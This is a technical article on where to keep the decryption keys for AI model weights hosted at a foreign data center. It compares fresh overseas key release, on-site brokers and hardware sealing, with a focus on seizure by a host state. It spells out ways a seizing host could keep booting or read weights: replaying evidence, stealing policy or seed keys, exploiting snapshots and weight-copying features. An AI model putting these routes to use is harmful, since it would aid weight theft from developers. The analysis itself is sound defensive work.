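# Where to keep the keys to AI model weights at a foreign data center: on-site key brokers, hardware-sealed keys, or a fresh release at every boot

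## Weight keys, attested machines and what a seizure changes

Model weights are the numbers that training produces in an AI model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model, so a developer that serves its model from someone else's data center abroad encrypts the weights stored there. It then has to protect the weight key, the symmetric key that both encrypts and decrypts the weights.

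Every machine in the building needs the weight key when it boots. The key can come from a service the developer runs overseas, a service inside the building, or a copy locked to the machine's own hardware. While relations are good, the choice is mostly about convenience and reliability. If someone seizes the site and the developer's network links stop working, the choice determines which machines can still boot and load the model. The *developer* here is the company that owns the weights and decides who may decrypt them. The *host* is whoever physically controls the facility, which is the data-center operator at first and, after a seizure, the state or group that took it.

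### One boot, from disk to protected memory

Readable weights have to exist somewhere in the building for as long as the model runs. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains that running a model takes full access to its weights, and that techniques for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet mature enough for models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

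Confidential computing is the attempt to make that somewhere a place the building's owner cannot look into. Its main tool is the confidential virtual machine (CVM), a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host's own software. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, publishes a reference architecture that uses CVMs to run proprietary models in buildings the model's owner does not control. A boot goes roughly like this:

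1. The operator powers on a server and launches a CVM. The disk holds the encrypted weights and the developer's software, which need not be secret.
2. As the CVM starts, the processor sets up its encrypted memory and takes a *measurement*, a cryptographic hash of the software and settings the machine booted with. Changing one byte of the software changes the hash.
3. The graphics processor (GPU) that will do most of the arithmetic starts in a confidential mode of its own.
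4. The CVM collects an *attestation* from the hardware. This is a signed statement of the machine's measurement and state, and the signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
5. The CVM sends the attestation to a *key broker*, the service that checks attestation and hands out the weight key. The broker verifies the signature, compares the measurement with the developer's approved list, and consults *collateral*: signed vendor data such as certificates, revocation lists and firmware status. If everything passes, it sends the weight key in a form that only this CVM can open.
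6. The CVM decrypts the weights in protected memory and loads them onto the GPU over an encrypted channel. It is now a *loaded instance*, a running copy of the model.

Steps 3 and 6 can vary. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, only the GPU can decrypt the weights, and the main processor passes along ciphertext. In the other, the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU, so both chips need protection. NVIDIA's architecture uses the second arrangement, with the weights readable inside the CVM and a protected GPU session. In both arrangements, the key ends up in hardware in the host's building.

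The broker's role ends at step 5. A loaded instance needs power and cooling to keep running, but it doesn't need to get the weight key from outside again.

### Wrapping and sealing

Two operations on keys come up constantly in what follows. *Wrapping* means encrypting one key under another. If *K* is the weight key and *R* is a second key, a developer can store *K* encrypted under *R* on an ordinary disk, and nobody can use it without *R*. The reason to bother is size. A trillion weights take up about a terabyte even at one byte each, while a typical weight key is 32 bytes long. To change which services can open the weights in future, the developer re-encrypts 32 bytes and leaves the terabyte alone. (This does nothing about anyone who already has *K*.)

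Wrapping *K* means that *R* must be protected too, since anyone who holds *R* and the wrapped copy can recover *K*. The chain of keys ends at the *root secret*, which a broker uses to derive or unwrap every key it hands out. A reviewer who wants to know what a building can decrypt by itself therefore has to look for the root secret as well as the weight key.

*Sealing* means encrypting data under a key that only one chip, running one approved measurement, can derive again. In outline, the chip computes

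$$S = \mathrm{KDF}(u, m)$$

where *u* is a secret built into the chip, *m* is the measurement of the software making the request, and KDF is a key-derivation function, a one-way recipe for making keys out of other secrets. A different chip has a different *u*, and altered software has a different *m*, so neither arrives at *S*. The original machine with the original software gets the same *S* every time, and no outside service takes part.

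### What confidential computing leaves open

Who owns the building may still matter, even though the weights are unreadable on disk, the host's administrators cannot read them in memory, and only software that the developer approved gets the key.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which accompanies the architecture, assumes that the platform operator runs the physical machines, firmware updates, CVM launches, network and storage. NVIDIA does not trust the operator with readable weights, model keys or decrypted memory, and the design guards against an administrator reading a CVM's memory or an intruder copying weights off a disk. But NVIDIA does trust the operator for "availability, correct launch mechanics, and approved platform operation". The operator can still power off a machine, block its network or refuse to launch it. The document also lists threats the design does not protect against,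 including vulnerable inference code, a compromised key-release administrator, side channels (leaks through timing, power draw and the like) and physical attack.

After a seizure, the developer can no longer trust the operator. In a threat model of this kind, "availability" concerns an operator who withholds service, but after a seizure the developer has the opposite worry, that the host will keep providing a service the developer wants to end. Encrypted memory does not prevent this. Attestation helps little, because it describes only hardware, software and settings, so a machine that boots the morning after a seizure produces the same measurement as it did the evening before. Whoever controls the release of keys has to learn about the seizure some other way and still be able to refuse to release them.

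NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attack, which matters for theft of the weights because a host that controls the building also has the chips and unlimited time to attack them. The research organization RAND has defined five security levels for model weights, the top two meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize it, RAND calls for hardware with built-in protection against physical attack at those two levels.

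People in the field seem to regard this as unfinished work. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank what AI security most needs. Wider use of confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which the agenda describes as something still to design and build, came eighth. (Several of the authors work for Irregular, as Pattern Labs is now called, which sells security services to AI laboratories. The paper discloses this.)

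### The Gulf in 2026

The United Arab Emirates is the most prominent place where a developer may face this decision. The UAE–US AI Campus is a planned 5-gigawatt project led by G42, an AI firm controlled by the country's national security adviser, who is also the president's brother. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster whose American partners include OpenAI and Oracle. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the single campus will now probably become a network of sites across the country, some perhaps underground, with air defenses. G42 said that work was going to plan. Construction has continued. In December, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction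 milestones at UAE-US AI campus* and Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts between them, were complete. Dispersing the campus would mean deciding where to keep the keys for more buildings. If the operator answers to the national security adviser, a "seizure" might amount to an instruction to a company he already controls.

The July 2026 rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets UAE government agencies and a list of approved companies receive advanced AI chips without a license, while other buyers in the country still need one. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, names G42 and its affiliate Core42 among the beneficiaries, along with OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and other American firms. The two Emirati AI companies on the list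 must become US companies by April 6, 2027 or apply again to stay on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the change by citing the military partnership and the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion of sensitive technology. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that firms like G42 can now host frontier models without the security conditions attached to earlier chip shipments, and that the US government has less visibility and legal authority to protect weights there. If that is right, more of the protection depends on what developers build into their own systems.

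As of early December 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported soldiers or officials seizing a data center that held a foreign developer's model weights, in the Gulf or anywhere else, though missiles have hit data centers. Analysts still take the possibility seriously. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, written after the deals of May 2025, warned that Gulf states might "even try to seize control of the chips" if AI became important enough to them or if they thought Washington had broken its commitments. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, describes a less overt risk that a state will change its regulations, taxes or national-security rules once the investor has spent the money and cannot move the asset. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that host governments may have lawful powers to make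 companies disclose data or alter operations, and that dependence on foreign sites gives those governments leverage in a crisis.

None of these analysts concludes that the risk should stop developers from hosting models abroad. Brookings says it does not necessarily make foreign hosting unacceptable, and asks which workloads belong in which jurisdictions and under what conditions. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended continuing to build secure data centers with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards. There is also a financial case for building abroad. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, and that before the war the UAE could get such a site running in about 22 months, the fastest of the ten countries they modeled. They nonetheless want democracies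 to host the buildout, because they expect the host countries to shape who controls AI. Where to keep the weight key is one of the few conditions that a developer hosting abroad can set for itself.

### After the cut

Suppose the host has seized the data center and controls the building, the power supply, the network and the clocks. Control of the clocks matters because certificates and time-limited permissions expire by the clock, and a host that can set the clock back may be able to keep them valid. All communication between the facility and the developer has also stopped, and we call the moment it stops *the cut*. It makes no difference to the keys whether the host pulled the cable, the developer closed its end, or a missile strike broke the connection.

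The host may now have any of three abilities, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

(a) *It can keep loaded instances running.* They already have what they need, so this is possible under all three designs, but the number of running instances will fall over time. As an illustration, suppose 1,000 instances are running at the cut and 1 percent of those remaining stop each day because of crashes, hardware faults or clumsy maintenance. After *t* days, about 1,000 × 0.99^*t* are left, which is 366 after 100 days and 26 after a year. A site-wide power failure would stop them all at once.

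(b) *It can boot new instances of the developer's approved software.* This requires a newly started CVM to be able to get the weight key after the cut. The host can then replace instances it loses, start the model on idle machines, and restart it after a power failure. It still has to run the developer's software, with any refusals, usage limits and access checks built into it, because altered software has a different measurement and gets no key.

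(c) *It can read the raw weights.* In this worst case, the host can copy the model to any other building, run it on any software it chooses, retrain it to remove its safeguards, or sell it, and the developer cannot get the weights back.

A host with (c) hardly needs (b), because it can run the model however it likes. But a host can have (b) without (c), because it can boot approved software for years without ever seeing the weights. A measure against one can also fail to prevent the other. RAND's requirements for the top two levels, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic report them, include generating and storing the key that protects the weights inside the protected hardware. That is sensible advice against theft, which is (c). But if the hardware is in the seized building, so is the key, and the host may have everything it needs for (b).

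When the question is whether a seized facility can "keep decrypting", the answer depends on (b).

### Three places to keep the key

The designs differ in what stays in the building when every machine is switched off. In every design, loaded instances hold the weight key or the decrypted weights in protected memory, so the table leaves out those copies.

| Design | Where the weight key sits | Where the root secret sits |
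|---|---|---|
| Fresh release from overseas at every boot | With the developer's key broker, overseas | Overseas, in the developer's custody |
| On-site broker | In the facility, wrapped under the root secret | In the facility, inside the broker's protected hardware |
| Sealed to each machine | On each machine's own disk, in sealed form | Overseas, for the first release only; after that, each chip's built-in secret does the same job |

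An *on-site broker* is a key broker that runs inside the hosting facility and can release keys without contacting the developer. It performs the same checks on the same attestations as an overseas broker. In the sealed design, a machine must pass a broker's checks only once, when it first receives the weight key. On later boots it unseals its own copy, and the only remaining check is built into the derivation of *S*, which requires the same chip running the same software.

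## Fetching the key from overseas at every boot

In the overseas design, the host has the encrypted weights, the software and the hardware, but it has to request the 32-byte decryption key from the developer at every boot.

### The exchange, message by message

NVIDIA's reference architecture uses Trustee, an open-source key broker from the Confidential Containers project. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes three services within Trustee. The Key Broker Service (KBS) receives requests and releases secrets. The Attestation Service checks the evidence that machines send against known-good measurements, called *reference values*, which a third service stores. In the overseas design, the developer runs all three at home.

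Before any boot in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model's owner signs the software image, encrypts the weights and writes the policy for releasing the key. The software supplier and the platform operator register the reference values. A developer worried about seizure would probably want to approve every reference value itself, since the operator may change sides.

The messages themselves follow the Confidential Containers project's specification, the *KBS Attestation Protocol*. Put together with NVIDIA's steps, a key release goes like this:

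1. *Request.* The CVM opens an HTTPS connection to the broker. It sends the protocol version and the type of protection its processor offers, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The broker's certificate lets the CVM confirm that it has reached the developer's broker and not an impostor.
2. *Challenge.* The broker replies with a *nonce*, a fresh value that it uses only once, and a session identifier.
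3. *Evidence.* The CVM generates a new key pair: a public key *pk*, and a private key *sk* that stays in protected memory. It hashes the nonce *n* together with the public key, giving *h* = H(*n*, *pk*). The processor then signs an attestation containing both *h* and the CVM's measurement. The CVM sends this to the broker along with *n*, *pk* and a signed report from the GPU.
4. *Verification.* Besides checking the signatures and the collateral, the Attestation Service confirms that *h* matches *n* and *pk*, and compares the measurement, firmware and GPU state with the reference values.
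5. *Policy.* The KBS decides whether a machine with this evidence may have this particular key. Trustee's default is to refuse anyone without valid hardware evidence. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* makes refusal mandatory whenever the evidence, reference values, policy or collateral don't match.
6. *Release.* The broker generates a one-time symmetric key *k* and sends two ciphertexts,

$$c_1 = \mathrm{Enc}_k(K), \qquad c_2 = \mathrm{Enc}_{pk}(k)$$

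where *K* is the weight key. The CVM uses *sk* to recover *k* from the second, then uses *k* to recover *K* from the first.

Intel's *Key Broker Service* (2024) describes a similar process, also using a nonce, signed evidence and a public key made inside the protected machine. The sample application that Intel (2024) publishes is an encrypted machine-learning model. One difference is that Intel's broker relies on a separate online service to verify the evidence and a separate key store to hold the keys, so a single boot may need three remote services to be working.

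Because step 3 involves two chips, a host might cheat by pairing a genuine processor with a GPU that isn't in confidential mode, or by submitting a report from a GPU in another machine. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for the combined result on Microsoft's cloud. Under this draft, the key's owner should release the key only if the verifier has established that every component is trustworthy and bound to the others.

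### What the nonce prevents

Without a nonce, the host could record a healthy machine's evidence in January and submit it again in June, after someone had found a flaw in that machine's firmware or tampered with it. The broker would receive an accurate but outdated description of the machine. The nonce ensures that the evidence is newer than the challenge, because nobody could have hashed *n* before the broker sent it.

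Replayed evidence alone would not reveal the weight key, because the broker would encrypt its reply to January's *pk*, and the matching *sk* disappeared when January's CVM shut down. But an attacker might have extracted *sk* before then, perhaps through a flaw that the developer has since patched. Without a nonce, that attacker could keep replaying the same evidence and collect every new weight key the policy allowed.

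The one-time key pair blocks a different trick, which matters more after a cut. A host can record the broker's reply during an ordinary boot and try to feed it to a CVM that boots later. Even if the host got past the HTTPS connection, the later CVM has a different *sk* and cannot open the recording. (Whether someone could eventually break the encryption on the recording is a question for "What a seized site can attack without a time limit".)

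Repeating the whole attestation exchange for every secret would slow the boot, so the specification also lets a CVM that has passed attestation once request more secrets for a limited time by presenting its session cookie or a signed token. A developer who decides to stop sending secrets to a site while the link is still up must therefore cancel live sessions as well as refuse new ones.

### What the building holds at each stage

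The table covers one machine's boot. It omits the secrets built into the chips and the encrypted weights, which stay on disk throughout.

| Stage | Weight key | Readable weights | Other secrets in protected memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered off | None | None | None |
| Booting, before release | None | None | The one-time private key |
| Booting, after release | In the CVM's memory | In the CVM's memory, then the GPU's | The one-time keys, the session token and the keys for the channel between processor and GPU |
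| Running | In the CVM's memory, unless the software erases it | In the GPU's memory, perhaps also the CVM's | The channel keys, perhaps the session token |
| Powered off again | None, if the software saved nothing it can reopen | None, on the same condition | None |

The developer needs to check whether its own software meets the condition in the last row. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* permits a CVM to write readable weights to its own encrypted storage if the policy allows it, and expects the CVM to clean up at shutdown. A host can prevent that cleanup by cutting the power. The leftover data is harmless if the storage key existed only in the CVM's memory. If the CVM can recover the key at its next boot, the data center holds a copy of the weights that can be decrypted without the developer, as in the hardware-sealed design.

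### Booting after the cut

A machine that boots the morning after the cut starts normally and sends its request to the broker. Nothing comes back.

The host controls the network, so it could redirect the request to its own broker, running Trustee, which is free to download. The certificate check in step 1 should prevent this. Even if it failed, the host's broker could issue a nonce, verify the evidence and approve the request, but it couldn't send *K*, which isn't stored on site. Turning back the clocks wouldn't help either, because the host has no expired permission that this would make valid again. The host therefore loses ability (b), booting new instances, at the moment of the cut.

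This depends on the developer's broker staying out of reach. If the broker answers requests from the public internet, a host with a satellite link or a helper abroad could reconnect from an address that looks unrelated to the site, so blocking the site's network addresses would achieve little. The developer could filter more effectively using attestation, because the evidence that Kostal and colleagues specify for Intel machines includes an identifier for the physical platform. Since the machine generates that identifier during its initial setup, a list of permitted machines looks safer than a list of banned ones. To cut off the site, the developer would remove all of its machines from the permitted list.

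A host that plans a seizure can first boot every idle machine while the developer is still releasing keys, so that as many instances as the hardware allows are already loaded when the releases stop. NVIDIA requires an audit trail of key releases, and a sudden burst of boots should stand out in it. A daily cap on the number of keys the broker releases to one site would do more, because it works even if nobody is reading the log.

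### How long loaded instances last

Instances already running when the cut happens keep running until something stops them. Public data on hardware failures gives a rough idea of how long that takes.

Suppose each server fails at a constant rate, with an average of *T* days between failures, and that a failure always destroys the loaded instance. The chance that a server is still running after *t* days is

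$$S(t) = e^{-t/T}$$

so half the servers are gone after *T* ln 2, or about 0.69*T*. An instance spread over *m* servers stops when any one of them fails, which gives it an average life of *T*/*m*.

The best-known figures come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs. With 8 GPUs per server, that is 2,048 servers and 7.76 interruptions a day, so *T* is about 264 days. Half the one-server instances would still be running after 183 days. An instance spread over four servers would last 66 days on average. The daily loss would be about 0.4 percent for one-server instances and 1.5 percent for four-server instances, compared with 1 percent in the earlier illustration.

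Although the number of one-server instances would decline, in total they would deliver as much computing from then on as the whole fleet would in *T* days at full strength. On the Llama 3 figures, a host that could never boot another machine would still get the equivalent of nearly nine months' full use of the site.

Newer data gives values of *T* from 156 to 435 days. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more recent Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which makes *T* 435 days. It also reports one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, which makes *T* 156 days at 8 GPUs per server. These two figures are hard to reconcile, because at the first rate 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 50 minutes. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures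 in 55 days on 63 servers with NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, which makes *T* 204 days.

New hardware can have far more frequent disruptions. *SIGMA* (2025) reports 5.52 disruptions a day during the first deployment of more than 1,600 early-life AI accelerators. If each server held eight of them, *T* was about 36 days.

| Data | *T*, days | Half of one-server instances gone after | Average life of a four-server instance |
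|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 264 | 183 days | 66 days |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 GPUs | 435 | 301 days | 109 days |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | 156 | 108 days | 39 days |
| Lablup | 204 | 141 days | 51 days |
| *SIGMA*, early-life hardware | 36 | 25 days | 9 days |

Excluding early-life hardware, half the one-server instances would be gone after between three and a half and ten months. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an even lower rate from IBM of 2 to 5 percent hardware failures a month. If that means 2 to 5 percent of servers, *T* would be between 20 and 50 months.

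### Which failures destroy a loaded instance

All the rates in the table come from training, where one fault can halt a job that spans thousands of machines. Many of those faults would leave a loaded instance intact. Meta's 419 interruptions include 54 software bugs, 35 network faults, 32 cases of host maintenance and 9 timeouts and dependency problems. None of these necessarily wipes a server's memory, and a host can postpone much of its maintenance to keep instances running. Excluding all four categories leaves 289 interruptions and raises *T* to 383 days.

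Lablup sorts GPU faults by the repair each one needs. A memory page fault needs only an application restart, a fault in the links between GPUs needs a GPU reset, and a GPU that has dropped off its connection to the server needs a reboot. Only the reboot is certain to erase both the weights and *K*. A reset clears the weights from the GPU, but the CVM keeps running. If it still has *K*, it can decrypt and reload the weights, provided its software will accept the reset GPU without contacting the broker. Of Lablup's 17 failures, 10 seem to have required a reset or worse (*T* of about 347 days), and at most 4 look like the loss of a whole server (*T* of about 866 days).

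Does any of this carry over from training to serving a model? For the hardware, mostly yes. *LUMEN* (2026), which is about recovering from failures in model serving, notes that serving clusters use the same GPUs and interconnects as training clusters and are exposed to the same faults. The software is another matter, and here the best evidence comes from NVIDIA. Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*, followed a production cluster with about 150 running copies of various models for 18 weeks. They counted 5,762 restarts of the inference engine, the program that loads the weights and answers requests. That is one restart per copy every 3.3 days. Over the same 18 weeks they saw only three episodes in which GPUs needed a reset. (They did not count cases where the cluster moved a copy to a different machine,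 so the loss of whole servers is probably missing from both numbers.)

The survival estimate depends heavily on whether the CVM still holds *K* after one of these engine crashes. A crashed engine in that cluster restarts inside the same *pod*, the unit in which the cluster schedules software, and in NVIDIA's confidential architecture each pod runs inside its own CVM, so the CVM would survive the crash. If it still holds *K*, the new engine can reload the weights and the instance keeps running. If the new engine has to get *K* from the broker again, the instance is lost. In that case, at one crash every 3.3 days, half the instances would be lost in a little over two days.

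The developer can choose between these outcomes by deciding whether the CVM erases *K* after loading the weights. Erasing it would shorten the host's use of the site from months to days, but every routine crash during a network outage would then interrupt service, as discussed in "What outages cost under each design".

Erasing the key may not be enough, though. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues built a service that holds the weights in GPU memory separately from the engine, so that a replacement engine can attach to them without reloading. Together with a standby engine, the service gets a failed copy running again in under 7 seconds. It suits most crashes, since at least 4,443 of the 5,762 restarts appear to have left the GPUs intact. A loaded instance can then survive a crash without needing *K*, so a developer who wants crashes to end instances after a cut has to make sure that a crash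 also clears the weights from GPU memory.

Failures are also uneven across servers, which helps the host. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Not every exclusion reflects a hardware failure, but if those three servers also had half of the failures, they would each average 19 days between failures and the other sixty would each average 388. The three would drop out within weeks, and half the fleet would still be running after about 250 days, compared with 141 if every server were equally reliable. A simple exponential curve fitted to the average failure rate will therefore tend to underestimate how long the last instances survive.

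The curve also assumes that failures are independent, so it doesn't account for a site-wide power loss. A host with good generators and some patience should still expect to keep a useful number of instances running for months, unless the developer's software requires crashed engines to get the key from the broker again.

### Moving, pausing and saving a loaded instance

The host could slow these losses by moving an instance off a failing server, or by saving it and restoring it later. How much of this it can do depends on the processor, the GPU and the developer's software.

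Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two processor technologies in NVIDIA's architecture, each define a procedure for live migration, which means moving a running virtual machine to another server. A protected helper program checks the destination and oversees the transfer of the encrypted memory. The CVM's launch settings determine whether it may migrate, and those settings appear in its attestation. The broker can therefore refuse the weight key to any CVM that permits migration. It should do so in this design, because migration would let an instance leave a failing server and keep running without rebooting.

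The GPU makes migration harder. The configurations in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* give the CVM whole physical GPUs and do not support dividing a GPU between virtual machines in confidential mode. Moving the instance would mean moving the contents of GPU memory onto another chip with different built-in secrets. Kostal and colleagues assume that a CVM's hardware stays fixed after setup. In their model, the platform must block the addition of a new GPU to a running CVM, and any change requires a full new attestation, which nobody is there to approve after the cut. The remaining risk is a CVM that still has *K* in its main memory and whose software will accept a replacement GPU without outside approval. Such a CVM could migrate without its GPU and reload the weights at the destination.

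Pausing is simpler, and the host can do it on either processor by giving the CVM no processor time. A paused instance can't crash from a software bug, so the host could keep some in reserve. But the weights stay in powered memory, so they are still lost if the server breaks down or loses power. If the host copies the paused CVM's memory to disk, it can't decrypt the copy after a reboot, because the processor holds the encryption key only while the machine is on.

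Snapshots that the developer's own software makes are more dangerous, because that software can see the weights. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues describe a feature that saves a fully started engine to durable storage, so that it can restart quickly even on a different GPU. The basic version of the snapshot includes the model weights, while a second version leaves them out because the separate memory service holds them. Inside a CVM, the risk would depend on how the software encrypted the snapshot. If the key existed only in the CVM's memory, the snapshot would be useless after a reboot, but if the machine could recover the key by itself, it could restart without the developer. An unencrypted snapshot on the host's disk would let the host read the weights, which is ability (c).

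Copying weights between machines could defeat this design. To speed up recovery in training, Salpekar and colleagues let a restarting machine fetch the latest saved state of the model directly from the GPUs of healthy neighboring machines, which makes sense inside a developer's own cluster. If the approved inference software had a similar feature, one loaded instance could pass the weights to any number of newly booted machines, and the host would regain ability (b) even though the broker was still out of its reach. The developer can leave the feature out, or require the sending machine to get permission from overseas before each transfer.

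### Google's connected appliance

Google already sells a system that limits how long loaded instances can run without contact. Its Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API runs Gemini 2.5 Flash in CVMs on a server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs at the customer's own site. Google Cloud requires a constant internet connection for attestation, and if this heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the CVMs shut down until it returns. At the Llama 3 failure rate, the same one-server instance without a heartbeat would run for 264 days on average before failing. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, Google supplies and manages the software and the customer is responsible for the hardware, but the documentation does not identify the component that counts the minutes or shuts down the CVMs. If that component runs inside the CVM, a host would have to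 defeat attested software or interfere with how it measures time to evade the limit. If it runs in the management software outside, a host with full control of the machine might be able to switch it off.

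## A key broker inside the facility

On-site brokers are usually installed so that machines can boot while the international link is down. A broker also lets a host that has been cut off keep booting them. How long the host can do this depends mostly on where the broker keeps its root secret.

### Protecting the broker from its own building

Trustee, the broker in NVIDIA's architecture, is ordinary server software, and whoever administers the server can read what it stores. Red Hat, which distributes a supported build, tells customers with workloads on untrusted infrastructure to deploy Trustee "in a trusted environment". In its sample configuration, the keys sit in a directory on the broker's disk or in the secret store of Kubernetes, the software that schedules programs across a cluster. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), which presents a different confidential Kubernetes architecture,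 rules out that store for its own broker because the cluster's control software can always read the plaintext. A host that seized a broker set up like the sample could copy the weight key within minutes and gain ability (c), reading the raw weights, without attacking any chip.

A separate vault behind the broker doesn't necessarily protect the keys. In NVIDIA FLARE's *HashiCorp Vault and Trustee KBS Joint Deployment Guide*, the administrator connects Trustee to Vault, a widely used secrets store, and pastes Vault's root token into Trustee's configuration file. Anyone who reads that file while Vault is unlocked can fetch every key stored in Vault. The guide is intended for deployments where both programs run in a secure data center.

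NVIDIA's blueprint for virtual machines has the model's owner upload its keys and release policy to an "on-prem KMS", a key-management service on the customer's own premises. That is reasonable until someone seizes the facility. For Kubernetes clusters, NVIDIA leaves the location open. Its *Validated Configuration Profile Template* has a field for recording whether the broker runs inside or outside the cluster and what stores the keys behind it. A reviewer should fill in that field first.

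A broker on the host's premises must run inside its own CVM or rely on tamper-resistant hardware. Setting up a broker in a CVM takes one round of contact with the developer. The developer verifies the broker's attestation, then either sends it a root secret or lets the CVM generate one, in which case the developer keeps an encrypted copy at its own site. The developer also uploads the release policy and the wrapped weight key. The broker can then answer requests without the developer.

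The developer must also decide who may change the policy later. Trustee stores a public key, and whoever holds the matching private key can replace the policy. NVIDIA FLARE's guide includes a command that installs a test policy approving every request. A host that found the private key on an engineer's laptop could run the same command and then collect the weight key on an unprotected machine, so the developer should keep the private key outside the host's country.

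A policy that checks too little is just as dangerous. dstack is Phala Network's open-source platform for confidential applications. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (mid-2025) found that the broker in the project's test setup released an application's keys without checking the hash that covers the application's startup script. A malicious host could edit the script, pass attestation, and have the script send the keys out. Phala responded by extending its documentation.

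### Five places for the root secret

The table shows whether the host can still boot new instances, ability (b), after each of three events, assuming a well-protected broker with a sensible policy.

| Root secret | After the cut | After one broker restarts | After the whole site loses power |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one broker's memory | Yes | No, until the owner re-enters it | No, until the owner re-enters it |
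| In several brokers' memory | Yes | Yes, if another broker is still running | No, until the owner re-enters it |
| Sealed to the broker's disk | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the same machine still works |
| In an on-site hardware security module | Yes | Yes, if the broker can log in unaided | Yes, on the same condition |
| Nowhere on site | No | No | No |

### In one broker's memory

Contrast, a product of the company Edgeless Systems, runs Kubernetes workloads in CVMs. Its broker is called the Coordinator. According to Edgeless Systems' *Secrets & recovery*, the Coordinator generates a random seed *r* when its owner first configures it, and derives its other keys from that seed. Each attested workload receives a secret

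$$W = \mathrm{KDF}(r, \mathrm{ID})$$

where ID is an identifier that the owner's configuration assigns to the workload. A developer using Contrast could encrypt the weight key under *W* and leave the result on any disk in the building. The Coordinator would never need to store the weight key, because *r* is enough to regenerate *W* for every machine that qualifies.

After a cut, a running Coordinator continues to hand out *W*, and new machines continue to boot, until the Coordinator restarts. Edgeless Systems' *Recover Contrast Coordinator* explains that a restarted Coordinator no longer has the key material it held in memory and waits for an operator to supply the seed. Workloads that start in the meantime stay stuck in initialization. If the host can't supply the seed, a single Coordinator crash has the same effect as losing the link in the overseas design.

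Whether the host can supply the seed *r* depends on where the owner's copy is stored. The Coordinator returns *r* to the owner in encrypted form. If the owner hasn't provided a key for this, Contrast's command-line tool generates one and saves it in the working directory. If an engineer ran the setup from a laptop at the site, that laptop may hold both the encrypted seed and the key that decrypts it. With those two files, the host could restart the Coordinator at any time. Worse, it could compute *W* on any computer and decrypt the weight key, since Edgeless Systems warns that the seed's owner can derive every workload secret.

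The host might also ask the developer to re-enter the seed. If the seizure comes before the cut, the host can stage a power failure, and the restarted Coordinator will look like any other restarted Coordinator. A developer that re-enters the seed out of routine then restores the host's ability to boot. The developer also needs to be sure that a genuine Coordinator is receiving the seed. IETF's *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), a draft published in September, lists Contrast among the remaining vulnerable implementations of a technique that puts attestation inside the connection handshake. I would settle whether the developer can confirm that the Coordinator is genuine before sending a seed to a site in doubt.

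Vault behaves similarly by default. Its master key can be split into shares, and each restart requires a minimum number of them. Where the people holding them are matters more than how many shares are required, because a host can compel people who work in the building. Edgeless Systems also offers a setup in which the Coordinator unlocks Vault automatically, so Vault can restart without those people as long as a Coordinator is running.

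### In several brokers' memory

Re-entering a seed by hand after every crash is a nuisance, so companies replicate the broker. Edgeless Systems' *Coordinator High-Availability* recommends running several Coordinators in production and shows how to scale from one to three. An administrator can delete any one of them, or restart all three in turn, and each replacement uses its peers to recover. In the sample output, the replacements start about 30 seconds apart. The seed survives this rolling restart even though every original process has been replaced.

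Asad and colleagues spell out how such a handover can work. Their broker, the Certificate Distribution Service (CDS), passes on a key for signing certificates, but the same steps would serve for any root secret *R*:

1. A new replica boots in a CVM and generates a key pair, *pk* and *sk*.
2. It sends a running replica an attestation that covers both *pk* and its own measurement.
3. The running replica checks the attestation and confirms that the newcomer's measurement equals its own.
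4. It returns Enc<sub>*pk*</sub>(*R*), which only the newcomer can open.

No step involves the developer. Ordinary hardware faults are very unlikely to break the chain, either. Suppose two brokers run on servers that each fail once every *T* days on average, and the host needs *d* days to start a replacement. If failures are independent, the average time until both brokers are down together is roughly

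$$\frac{T^2}{2d}$$

With the Llama 3 figure of 264 days for *T* and a generous full day for each replacement, that comes to about 95 years. By contrast, half the one-server loaded instances in the overseas design would be lost within six months.

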